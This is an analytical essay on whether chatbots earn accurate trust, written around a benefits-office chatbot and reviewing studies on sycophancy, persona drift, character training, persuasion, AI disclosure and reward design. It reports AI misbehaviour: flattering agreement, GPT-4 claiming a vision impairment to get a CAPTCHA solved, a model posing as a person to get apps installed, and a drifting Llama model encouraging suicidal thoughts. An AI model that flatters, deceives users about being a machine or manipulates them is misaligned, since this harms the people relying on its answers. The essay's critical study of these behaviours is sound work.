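A record won't stop the chatbot from changing its conclusion to please her. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026) gives the clearest evidence on how users react to this. In the study, 224 people in the United States discussed driverless cars with a chatbot running on GPT-4o, which opened with a balanced overview. After learning the person's opinion, one version stayed balanced, while another supported that opinion and played down the other side. The chatbot's tone was also either complimentary or neutral.

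People felt less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws when the chatbot came round to their view. How authentic they found it depended on its tone:

| Tone | Stayed balanced | Adapted to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

In average ratings on a seven-point scale, changing its position made the chatbot seem less genuine when it paid compliments but more genuine when it kept a neutral tone. Sun and Wang conclude that neutral chatbots could win too much trust by adapting without the flattery that might make users wary.

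That danger is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. The difference between the two rows is statistically significant (p = .033), but judging by the reported standard errors, neither row's gap is clearly distinguishable from chance by itself. The link to trust comes from a statistical analysis in which authenticity ratings partly account for trust ratings, and that analysis can't show that one caused the other. Participants also noticed the change in tone only slightly, rating the complimentary version 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral one 4.81.

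Driverless cars are a matter of opinion, so the study couldn't count how often people accepted wrong answers, but the benefits office can. Suppose the chatbot says that a lodger's rent counts as income, and the claimant replies, "I'm sure it doesn't." If the rule is clear, the chatbot should keep its answer. But if she adds that the lodger left in March, it should change its answer and say why. The office can script both kinds of reply and measure how often the chatbot gives way without a reason and how often it fails to update when it has one. It needs both measures because a chatbot that never changed its answer would score perfectly on the first.

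### When the character drifts

A chatbot can gradually move away from the character its developer or system prompt specified, even if it still gets its facts right. Researchers call this persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues (2024) had Meta's LLaMA-2-70B converse with itself and found significant drift within eight rounds.

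One proposed explanation involves attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier piece of text influences the next word. The system prompt may be most of the text the model has at the start of a conversation, but only a small part of it after eight rounds. If this explanation is right, a chatbot should drift further the longer people talk to it, and the office could reduce the problem by repeating its instructions at intervals.

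More recent work suggests that length matters less than this account implies. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured drift inside three models whose internal workings can be inspected. They recorded each model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing text) while it played up to 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost, and again while it answered as its ordinary self. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant, which gave them a direction along which they could place any reply by how assistant-like it was.

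They then generated conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. The models stayed close to their usual character when discussing coding and writing, but moved well away from it when the simulated user talked through emotional troubles or pressed them about their own consciousness. The content of the latest user message accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in how close the next reply was to that character. Practical questions tended to bring a model back. The user's latest message therefore seems to matter more than gradual drift, though the two are hard to separate fully because people's messages also change during a conversation.

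A benefits chatbot will probably stay in character when a claimant asks which form to fill in, but it may not when a claimant writes that she is about to lose her home and can't cope. In one of the simulated conversations with a distressed user, a Llama model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. The chatbot needs a tested procedure for connecting distressed claimants with a person, since a system prompt about tone may not keep it in character.

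Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift by placing a floor under the assistant-like part of the activations:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the assistant direction and ⟨h, v⟩ is how far h extends along v. If that distance is below the floor τ, the formula raises it to τ. Otherwise it leaves h unchanged. When the formula was applied across several layers of two models, harmful replies to prompts that assigned a harmful role fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Only an organisation that can alter the model's internal calculations can use the method, and the office probably rents its model from a supplier.

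The conversations in that study were short. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, examined much longer ones, using donated records of 57 real work sessions, mostly programming. They copied a session at various points, asked the copy an unrelated question and then discarded the copy, so that the questions couldn't influence the rest of the session. One question was about the model's favourite programming language. In a fresh chat, a model might reply that it has no preferences, but after hours of work it might choose Python.

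Another model scored how assistant-like each reply was, from 0 to 3. The researchers compared each session with meaningless filler text of the same length to separate the effect of real work from the effect of length. They tested one long session on 23 models, and 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real work than after the filler. The change was often present at the earliest point measured and didn't grow steadily. Replacing older text with a summary did not reliably reset it.

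Inserting one short exchange, with a reminder of the model's identity and an example of the expected style, restored the original manner in nearly all the models tested. Control versions of the exchange suggested that the reminder may not have caused the change, and that a more general interruption might have the same effect.

Choosing Python instead of claiming to have no preferences is a small change, and we can infer little about competence from it. When the models continued the same task, those with the real session in their history used their software tools more accurately. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the information about the task in that session. In ordinary chat, though, the same history made models ignore instructions about format and write much longer replies. An office's chatbot could similarly apply the rules correctly but bury the verdict in a long message.

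A builder can monitor drift by asking the same test questions early and late in a conversation. *SPASM* (2026) turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures drift as the distance between the lists for the first answer and a later one. This may be adequate for checking tone, but it is risky for checking eligibility, because "you qualify" and "you don't qualify" share so much wording and subject matter that the distance between them may be small. The office should compare the verdicts directly.

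### Training a character and testing it

Developers can also make a character more stable by training it into the model instead of describing it in a system prompt. Companies call this character training and publish few details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released a full version of the process in *Open Character Training* and applied it to three small models and 11 characters, including humorous, poetic and loving ones.

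The researchers first wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each character, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model answered a range of questions in that character, and the small model answered them in its usual way. The researchers then trained the small model to be more likely to produce answers like the larger model's and less likely to produce its usual ones. Finally, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on all of these.

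To measure the effect of character training, Maiya and colleagues had a model choose one of two traits to adopt, then had another model infer the choice from its reply. Thousands of these choices gave a ranking of about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after, so the different models had come to resemble the same character. They also report that the trained characters held up better than characters set by system prompts when sent messages designed to break them, and that the models lost little or no general ability.

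Two of the 11 characters were a flatterer who always agrees with the user and a saboteur who disguises harmful advice as help. The method can therefore stabilise a character that nobody should trust, so the office would still have to measure whether claimants accept the chatbot's wrong answers.

Personality questionnaires are a more familiar way to test for a stable character. In a study at Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, Sophie Körner and her colleagues gave standard questionnaires to seven language models and 70 people. Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026) reports that when the researchers asked one chatbot the same questions a day later, its answers were very consistent. Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية؟* ("Does artificial intelligence have a personality?") gives the correlation between the two sets of scores as 0.88,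 about what researchers usually find in people.

One day is a short test, and not every model does as well. *Personality testing of large language models* (Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić, 2024) tested seven models twice and found limited stability overall, though Llama 3 and GPT-4o were more consistent than some others. Some of the variation comes from random sampling. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* tested three OpenAI models repeatedly and found that changing the temperature or how long a model reasons altered the spread of its scores but hardly changed their averages.

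Stable answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence of how a chatbot will behave. It may consistently describe itself as conscientious and still regularly add up wages wrongly. Tests written for humans might suit language models poorly, so Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, built a 300-item questionnaire around things that language models do. He gave it to 25 models, and their descriptions of themselves still failed to predict their behaviour.

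The personality users perceive in a chatbot can also differ from the model's self-reports. In an older experiment, people read conversations with Meena, a Google chatbot, and judged the speaker's personality. *Implicit Perception of Differences between NLP‐Produced and Human‐Produced Language* reports that the agreeableness they perceived varied more for Meena's chats than for human ones. To find out whether its chatbot seems like the same character from one visit to the next, an office should ask people who have read or had both conversations.

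### Memory and model updates

A language model does not remember a claimant after the conversation ends. If the chatbot refers to her case next month, the software has stored notes and put them back into the context window. She may forgive missing notes, but outdated ones are more dangerous. She may find it reassuring that the chatbot already has her details, but if her son has moved back in and it relies on last month's note without telling her, its answer will be wrong. When the chatbot lists the facts it is relying on, it should therefore include their dates. Testing this requires simulated claimants who return after their circumstances have changed.

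Replacing the model can change how a chatbot behaves, even if its name stays the same. The office may have no choice about when this happens, because suppliers retire old models. It can keep the system prompt, but a new model may respond to the same instructions differently. On the repeated questionnaires above, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had the same average score for agreeableness (4.27 out of 5), but GPT-5 scored higher for conscientiousness (4.69 against 4.12).

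Changes in accuracy are more serious, and an improved average can hide them. Suppose the old model answered 160 of 200 test questions correctly and the new one answers 170. The new model corrects 30 of the old model's 40 errors but gets 20 questions wrong that the old model got right. Software engineers call these new errors regressions. If all 20 concern self-employed earnings, most new claimants will be better off, but a self-employed claimant who has had months of correct answers will have good reason to trust the chatbot on the questions it now gets wrong. The office should compare the two models question by question, and either fix the regressions before release or warn the people they affect.

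People can also mind a change in a chatbot's character for its own sake. Early in 2023 the companion app Replika stopped its characters from engaging in erotic role play, and many users complained that their companion was no longer the same. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some saying they had lost a friend, so the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

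These reactions show that some users value continuity, sometimes intensely, but not that continuity made their trust more accurate. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had reversed an update to the same model, GPT-4o, because it had become "overly flattering or agreeable" (quoted in Sun and Wang). Keeping the model's character steady would have been the wrong aim in that case. People who use a companion every day are also much more attached to it than a claimant is to a benefits chatbot, so the strength of their protests is a poor guide to how strongly a claimant would react.

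### The missing experiment

There is no direct evidence on whether a stable identity makes people trust a chatbot more, or more accurately. Studies of drift and character training mostly measure the models, often with another model playing the user. Sun and Wang studied real users, but only for a single conversation of about six minutes. No published experiment seems to have had people use a chatbot for weeks, changed its character for a randomly chosen half of them, and then counted the right and wrong answers they accepted.

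Such an experiment would also need to vary reliability. Volunteers could use a chatbot on made-up cases for four weeks. After two weeks, its name and manner would change for half of them, and half of each group would get a less accurate model. If people with the familiar name and manner went on accepting answers after accuracy fell, while those who noticed a new character became more careful, a stable identity would be making over-reliance worse. If the new character only made people reject right answers, that would be a reason to keep the old one.

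Until somebody runs it, a builder has to rely on more ordinary reasons. A steady name and style help a claimant recognise the official service, which matters when it asks for payslips, because a sudden change of manner could look like fraud. But a fraudster can copy both, so the claimant also needs an independent way to check, such as a web address printed on the office's letters. A steady layout also helps her find the verdict and the deadline. Neither reason requires the office to hide a change of model. It can keep the name and tell returning users what has changed, particularly where answers they relied on may now differ.

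## Getting people to act on a chatbot's request

A familiar name and manner may help a claimant recognise the benefits office's chatbot, but her claim moves forward only if she uploads her payslips. Researchers have measured how often people comply when a language model asks them to install an app, give to charity or sign a petition. The models did well, and in two of the studies they did better than people, but none of the studies shows that trust was the reason. The best field evidence on a request with a real cost comes from calls about overdue loans, where an older kind of machine was clearly worse than human callers at getting people to repay.

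### A week of chat and a harmless app

The study closest to the question is *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a language model could win the trust that romance-baiting scams depend on. In these scams, criminals befriend someone by text for weeks and then steer them into fake investments. For seven days, 22 people, mostly from a university community, exchanged texts with two partners. One was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was a language model that the researchers presented as a person.

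On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install an app. The apps were harmless. The researchers report that 46% of participants did as the model asked and 18% did as the human asked.

Participants also rated the model higher than the other partner on overall trust (p = .007) and emotional trust (p = .004), which includes being able to confide in someone. They rated it higher on reliableness too, which covers keeping promises, but that difference could more easily be chance (p = .076). With so few participants, these results don't show that the model was better at winning emotional trust than at seeming reliable.

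The compliance figures need checking, because the paper gives no counts. Four people out of 22 is 18%, but no whole number out of 22 rounds to 46%. Ten people would be 45.45%, so somebody may have rounded twice. If ten people installed the model's app and four installed the human's, the strength of the evidence depends on how many installed both. Everyone received both requests, so the comparison rests on the people who agreed to only one of them. If n people agreed to only one, and c of those chose the human's app, the probability of a split at least this uneven when neither partner is really more persuasive is

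p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, c)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of n.

| Installed both apps | Only the model's | Only the human's | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | .03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | .07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | .11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | .15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | .18 |

Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but report no test of it. With these counts, the difference is significant at the usual .05 level only if everyone who complied with the human also complied with the model.

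The human recommended a puzzle app and the model recommended a productivity app, each with its own pretext, so some participants may have preferred the productivity app regardless of who recommended it. The partners had also introduced themselves as part of the study team, so participants could reasonably have assumed that the app was safe or that trying it was part of the study.

The week of contact was also unusual because participants had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas most people can ignore a stranger's messages. Participants sent 70% to 80% of all their messages to the model. The model's advantage may therefore have come partly from keeping the conversation going, even though the human partners chatted as part of their regular work so that other duties wouldn't interfere. Ten of the 32 people who started the study dropped out, so those who remained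 were probably more willing than average to continue.

The paper doesn't report whether the people who trusted the model most were the ones who installed its app, which is the most important gap for a builder. Trust and compliance were both higher for the model on average, but one need not have caused the other. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire at the end of the study, so agreeing to the request could also have raised their ratings.

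Even if people complied because they trusted the model, nobody should copy the design. The model gave a false identity and a false reason for its request, so any such trust was misplaced. One participant wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real".

### Donations to a charity

A much larger experiment tested a request that cost people a small amount of money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave 2,888 online participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each person had a text conversation that typically lasted about ten minutes. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, which the researchers had instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Others talked to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had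 raised over £800,000 for the same charity. A control group discussed an unrelated subject with an AI. Nobody was told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

Compared with the control group, the model raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers raised it by about 7p. The gap of nearly 15p is very unlikely to be due to chance, and its plausible range is 11p to 18p. The paper's description of the model as more than three times as effective is much less certain, because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly have been anything from 1.5p to 11.6p.

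Most of the model's advantage over the canvassers came from larger donations. Those who donated gave about 13p more with the model, and the share who donated anything was 6 percentage points higher. The 6-point difference is more relevant to the benefits office, because a claimant either uploads a payslip or doesn't.

The canvassers also had to type each message from scratch, couldn't paste in prepared text, and couldn't start typing until the other person had replied. Hackenburg and colleagues imposed these rules partly to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, and they acknowledge that the rules may have slowed the canvassers down.

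Speed mattered a great deal in the researchers' experiments on political opinions. In one, AI models competed with elite debaters, all at least semifinalists in a major international competition, to win people over to a policy. Although the debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have said in their place, the models moved people's opinions about 4 points further on a 100-point scale. This advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' message length and typing speed. People rated the restricted models as 7.5 points *more* humanlike, but found their arguments weaker and felt they had learned less from them. The models' advantage therefore seems to have come from how much information they supplied, and sounding more human didn't make up for supplying less. The researchers did not repeat this test with donations.

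When results were averaged over each group of persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation also predicted changes of opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were poor at noticing falsehoods, as their sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. If the same is true of requests, a benefits chatbot that made six reassuring claims about data protection might get more uploads than one that made two, even if some of the six were wrong.

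About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another £1 and the same choice. The conversation had led to donations on the day, but neither the model's effect nor the canvassers' was still detectable.

### Changing minds without changing behaviour

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier study that year by several of the same researchers, tested whether changes in people's opinions go together with changes in their behaviour. If so, a builder could ask people whether the chatbot convinced them instead of paying to measure what they do. In two experiments with 14,779 people, AI models tried to change opinions and to get people to act, for example by signing a real petition or donating to charity. The conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points.

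But the researchers found no evidence that the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated. Supplying information helped to change attitudes, as it had in earlier studies, but the researchers found no such benefit for behaviour. A team that worded its payslip request by asking people which version was most convincing could therefore pick one that doesn't increase uploads.

The REA experiment was tiny, but it pointed the same way. Small talk improved extroverts' trust ratings without detectably changing what people would pay. Neither result rules out a link between trust and action, and opinions about a policy are different from trust in a chatbot. Still, both results suggest that the office should count uploads and treat ratings as secondary.

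### Asking people to repay a debt

Installing an app takes a few minutes, and nobody in the charity experiment could lose more than a £1 bonus. People have much stronger reasons to resist a request to make an overdue loan payment, which *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied. A large online lender in China used both human and AI callers to phone borrowers who had missed a payment. The AI callers followed prepared scripts in a voice that borrowers could easily recognise as synthetic.

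Each month the company took a random sample of borrowers who had fallen behind for the second time. AI callers contacted half of them until the fifth day after the missed payment, and then human callers took over. Human callers handled the other half throughout. By the fifth day, the share of the overdue amount collected was 12 percentage points lower in the group that AI had called. The gap fell to 2 points by day 10 and to 0.8 points by day 30.

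It barely changed over the next 11 months. Borrowers whom an AI called first were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of the following 12 monthly payments. A poor start with a human caller did less harm. When the first call came at a weekend or from an inexperienced person, repayments caught up within days.

A second comparison used the company's rule for assigning late loans. AI callers permanently kept nearly all loans with 300 yuan (about $42) or less left to repay, while human callers took over larger ones by the sixth day. Loans just above and just below this cutoff should be similar in other ways. Collections on the AI side were 9 points lower after a month and still about 5 points lower after a year.

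These gaps have several possible causes, one of which is that human callers phoned nearly one more time per day. Choi and colleagues therefore also compared only the first call that each borrower answered. In that comparison, borrowers who spoke to an AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay and 18 points less likely to pay that day. When they did promise, they were less likely to keep the promise.

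Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine feels less binding, and that people find it less unpleasant to do wrong in front of a machine than in front of a person. That is plausible, but the deadlines also differed. The AI asked for payment within two hours and accepted nothing later than the end of the day, while human callers could accept a promise to pay by the end of the following day. A tighter deadline could produce both fewer promises and more broken ones, even if borrowers felt equally bound by a promise to either caller.

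The scripts were also limited, since the software sorted everything a borrower might say into seven categories, and 22% of calls ended in a long silence. A current language model could discuss someone's circumstances far more flexibly, which might close part of the gap, but borrowers still might not feel any obligation to the caller.

The study's results by credit score help to separate these explanations. A year after the missed payment, the gap between AI and human callers was about 2 points for borrowers with good credit scores, and larger for those with poor ones. Borrowers with good scores may only have needed a reminder, which a script can deliver. Those with poor scores probably found it harder to pay, so they needed persuading. If this is right, a benefits chatbot should do well with claimants who forgot to upload their payslips, and worse with those who are reluctant to.

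A newer study, *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026), compared human and AI communication in an experiment with 3,514 people in 11 European countries. Two of its three authors work for PAIR Finance, a debt collection company. According to Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors*, participants responded to scripted calls from either a human representative or an AI voice assistant, and felt less judged by the AI.

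When a chatbot asks about money troubles, not feeling judged could make people either more or less likely to comply. A claimant may find it easier to admit how little she earns, but a borrower may also find it easier not to pay, which is close to what Choi and colleagues think happened in China.

### What it costs to say "I am an AI"

The people who installed apps and gave to charity didn't know they were dealing with a machine, but the Chinese borrowers could hear that they were. That may explain some of the difference in results. It matters for the benefits office because its chatbot should say that it is a machine, and in some places the law requires it to.

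Chatbots concealing that they are machines became a public concern soon after language models could hold a convincing conversation. In 2023, OpenAI described a safety test in which GPT-4 asked an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The case shows that a model could produce such a lie, but a single exchange with someone who was being paid to help is little evidence about trust.

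*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) analysed sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, whom a company had randomly assigned to a chatbot or a human worker. Choi and colleagues describe the calls as offering customers an attractive loan renewal. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation began, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

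This fall is relative, so if 20 customers in 100 would have bought from the undisclosed chatbot, about 4 would have bought from the disclosed one. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and empathetic, although its competence hadn't changed.

The effect was smaller among customers who had experience with AI, and when customers were told later in the call that they were talking to a program. Many more people have experience with AI now than in 2019, so an office that expected to lose four-fifths of its uploads would probably be too pessimistic. The benefits office shouldn't delay telling claimants, although the paper presents this as a useful strategy. A claimant who learns that she is talking to a program only after describing her finances can't take that into account when deciding what to say.

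Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, separated what people believe about a partner from how the partner behaves. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain by not cooperating. Half played with a person and half with a learning algorithm. The researchers told some of each group the truth about which kind of partner they had and misled the rest.

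Participants cooperated 46% of the time when they played with the algorithm, compared with 41% when they played with a person. But people who believed they were playing with a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less, which cancelled out the algorithm's advantage. This belief had no detectable effect in the first round, but from the second round through the 50th, people cooperated less with supposed bots, however cooperative the partner had been.

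Experience with a good partner therefore didn't repair the damage. The researchers also tried an honest appeal, telling another 190 people that those who treat the bot as if it were human tend to do better, but this made essentially no difference.

Part of the drop in cooperation may come from how the algorithm works. It lowers its expectations when its partner doesn't cooperate, and then becomes less likely to seek mutual cooperation. A label that made people slightly less cooperative at the start could have made the algorithm less cooperative too, which would widen the gap. The players also couldn't talk to each other, so the experiment was quite different from a conversation about rent support.

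Newer evidence on language models is mixed. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes a study by Dvorak and colleagues (2024) in which participants played two-player economic games that measured trust, fairness, cooperation and coordination. Participants behaved less prosocially on all four measures when they knew the other player was GPT. But Hackenburg and colleagues, reviewing research on persuasion, report that studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. In the quiz experiments described earlier, people who mistook their human advisor for an AI were also no less likely to be persuaded.

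These results are compatible if disclosure matters more for some decisions than others. A good argument is still good when a machine makes it, but cooperating or keeping a promise depends more on what people feel they owe the other party, and they may feel they owe a machine very little. This explanation fits the evidence reasonably well, but no experiment has tested it directly. The sales calls fit it less neatly, because customers also judged the machine less knowledgeable.

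The kind of machine may also matter. *When Trust Collides* (2025) points out that most earlier research treats rule-based programs and language models as a single category of AI partner. Someone told in 2019 that she was dealing with "a bot" probably pictured something less capable than a claimant would today.

Disclosing that the interviewer is a chatbot might even help when the request is for private information. In the medical interview study mentioned at the start, people revealed more to a virtual interviewer presented as AI than to one presented as operated by a human. A claimant embarrassed about her earnings may prefer to report them to a program, unless she is more worried about where her payslips will go afterwards.

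### Which requests people act on

The studies differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to say why a machine did better in one and worse in another.

| Request | Cost to the person | Did they know it was a machine? | Contact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install an app | A few minutes | No | Daily for a week | 46% complied with the model, 18% with a person |
| Donate from a bonus | Up to £1 | No | One conversation | The model raised donations by 21p, canvassers by 7p |
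| Cooperate in a game | A small payoff | Told yes or no, sometimes falsely | At least 50 rounds | About 10 points less cooperation with a supposed bot |
| Renew a loan | A financial commitment | Some did | One call | Purchases fell by about 80% when the machine said so first |
| Repay a debt | The overdue amount | Yes, from its voice | Repeated calls | AI callers collected 12 points less by day 5 |

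Current language models can match or beat human persuaders when the request is small and one-off and people think they are dealing with a person. The charity experiment is strong evidence for this, and the app study adds only a little. Neither study applies closely to the benefits chatbot, which will tell people it is a machine and ask for something more sensitive.

The evidence that higher stakes reduce a machine's influence is weaker than it looks in the table, because the debt callers were also older, scripted and easy to recognise. The comparison between borrowers with good and poor credit is more useful because all of them dealt with the same system. Nobody has yet published an experiment in which a current language model, openly identified as one, makes both a low-stakes and a high-stakes request of the same people.

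Studies have found that people comply less when they are told they are dealing with a machine, whether they deal with it once or repeatedly. The size of this effect is uncertain for today's chatbots. Lower compliance isn't always a loss, because a claimant who learns that she is talking to a program and takes her payslips to the counter instead has still completed her claim. The office should therefore count payslips that arrive by any route within, say, two weeks, as well as uploads during the chat.

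When a chatbot has to ask repeatedly, its first request may affect how people respond to later ones. The effect of one persuasive conversation on donations was undetectable a few months later, but a bad start with an AI debt caller still had an effect after a year. If claimants have to send a payslip every month, the office shouldn't push hard for the first one. To test whether an early request from the chatbot does lasting harm, the office could have a caseworker make the first request to a random half of claimants, then compare how many payslips each half sends on time over the following year.

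Naming a caseworker might help even when the chatbot makes the request. Choi and colleagues cite research in which text reminders improved loan repayment only when they named the bank manager who had previously served the borrower. If a particular caseworker will read the payslips, the chatbot can name that person, which also tells the claimant who will see her file.

Whatever the office tries, more uploads alone won't show that it worked. In an invented example, a friendlier request raises uploads from 60% to 75% when the office needs the payslips, and from 40% to 70% when it already holds the claimant's earnings and has asked by mistake. The gap falls from 20 percentage points to 5. More claims go through, but claimants become much worse at refusing requests they have good reason to refuse.

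## Training a model to be trusted

Rewording a payslip request changes only one message. An office with a larger budget could ask its supplier to change the model so that claimants trust it after every conversation. Developers can't train a model on trust directly, because trust is in the claimant's mind. They train it on things they can collect in bulk, such as replies that sound caring or ratings from users, and these can improve while the answers get worse.

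### How a rating steers training

One method is to fine-tune the model on warm replies until it produces similar ones. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, each reply receives a score, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's models go through both. The score combines signals such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves.

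An invented example shows how such a score can mislead developers. Suppose they rate a model as

rating = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.5 × warmth

where both run from 0 to 1. Each unit of effort either adds 0.01 to accuracy, or adds 0.05 to warmth and takes 0.01 off accuracy. The developers have ten units to spend.

| | Accuracy | Warmth | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Ten units spent on accuracy | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
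| Ten units spent on warmth | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Putting everything into warmth raises the rating by 0.20, compared with only 0.05 for accuracy. Developers who followed the rating would choose warmth, and the model's error rate would rise from 20% to 30%.

Accuracy makes up half of the rating, but warmth is so much cheaper to add that this doesn't protect it. If accuracy has weight r and warmth has weight 1 − r, one unit of effort raises the rating by

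- 0.01r if developers spend it on accuracy
- 0.05(1 − r) − 0.01r if they spend it on warmth

Accuracy is the better investment only when r is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Even if warmth did not reduce accuracy, pursuing a higher rating could still leave a model less reliable than it could have been. Ten units of warmth would then raise the rating by 0.25, so developers would have even more reason to choose it. The model would still be wrong 20% of the time, when the same effort could have lowered that to 10%.

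Real ratings are probably less sensitive to accuracy than this one, because people can only mark down mistakes they notice. If they notice half of them, putting ten units into accuracy raises the rating by 0.025, while putting ten into warmth raises it by 0.225. They may notice fewer than half. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people were not much better than chance at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

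The example also assumes that people reward a pleasing manner and that the manner costs accuracy. Researchers have tested both assumptions.

### Trust in a model that takes the user's side

Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common it is and how it affects people. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

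The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of these disputes and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those whose chatbot took their side became more certain that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

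Across the experiments, people trusted the sycophantic model more and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in an earlier version of the paper, which had the same title and covered two of the experiments, that people also rated the sycophantic model's replies about 9% higher for quality. A developer who trained on those ratings would train the model to take people's side.

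In the imagined disputes, people placed more trust in the reply that contradicted the readers' verdict, so if we treat that verdict as correct, they trusted the less reliable reply more. The live chats can't show this, because the researchers had no independent verdict on each conflict, and some of those participants may have been in the right.

In one of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The chatbot's agreement affected both, so removing the friendly language would not have solved the problem.

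In the driverless-car study described earlier, Sun and Wang found that compliments can even make people wary. Of the people whose chatbot both praised them and came to agree with them, 26 wrote sceptical comments about it. One compared it to a "yes man". A participant whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone took this as a sign that he had made good points. People who used the neutral chatbot that agreed with them kept or strengthened their original opinion 73% of the time, compared with 57% for those whose neutral chatbot stayed balanced.

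Compliments made the chatbot feel more like a social presence (4.10 against 3.56 on a seven-point scale), and people who felt this more strongly also trusted it more. But when the chatbot praised people and also changed its position to agree with them, it seemed less authentic, which went with lower trust. Sun and Wang report these as separate indirect effects, so we can't tell how the praise and the agreement affected trust overall.

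Their sceptical participants and Cheng's trusting ones may differ because they had different things at stake. Few people need a chatbot to agree with them about driverless cars, but many want to hear that they behaved well in a quarrel. A claimant who is short of rent money also has a strong reason to welcome a "yes".

### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update that it soon reversed. By its own account, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company watched how people used it for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

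The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and gave it fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The invented rating shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives accuracy 80% of the weight and warmth 20%, which makes accuracy the better investment. The developers then add user ratings that weight the two equally and count for a third of the total. The overall weight on accuracy falls to 70%, just below the tipping point of 71%, so warmth becomes the better investment even though the main signal still favours accuracy.

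OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed.

The account is more useful on why the company released the update. The results of its standard tests generally looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went with the users' approval over the testers' impressions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's published description of how its models should behave has a section against sycophancy.

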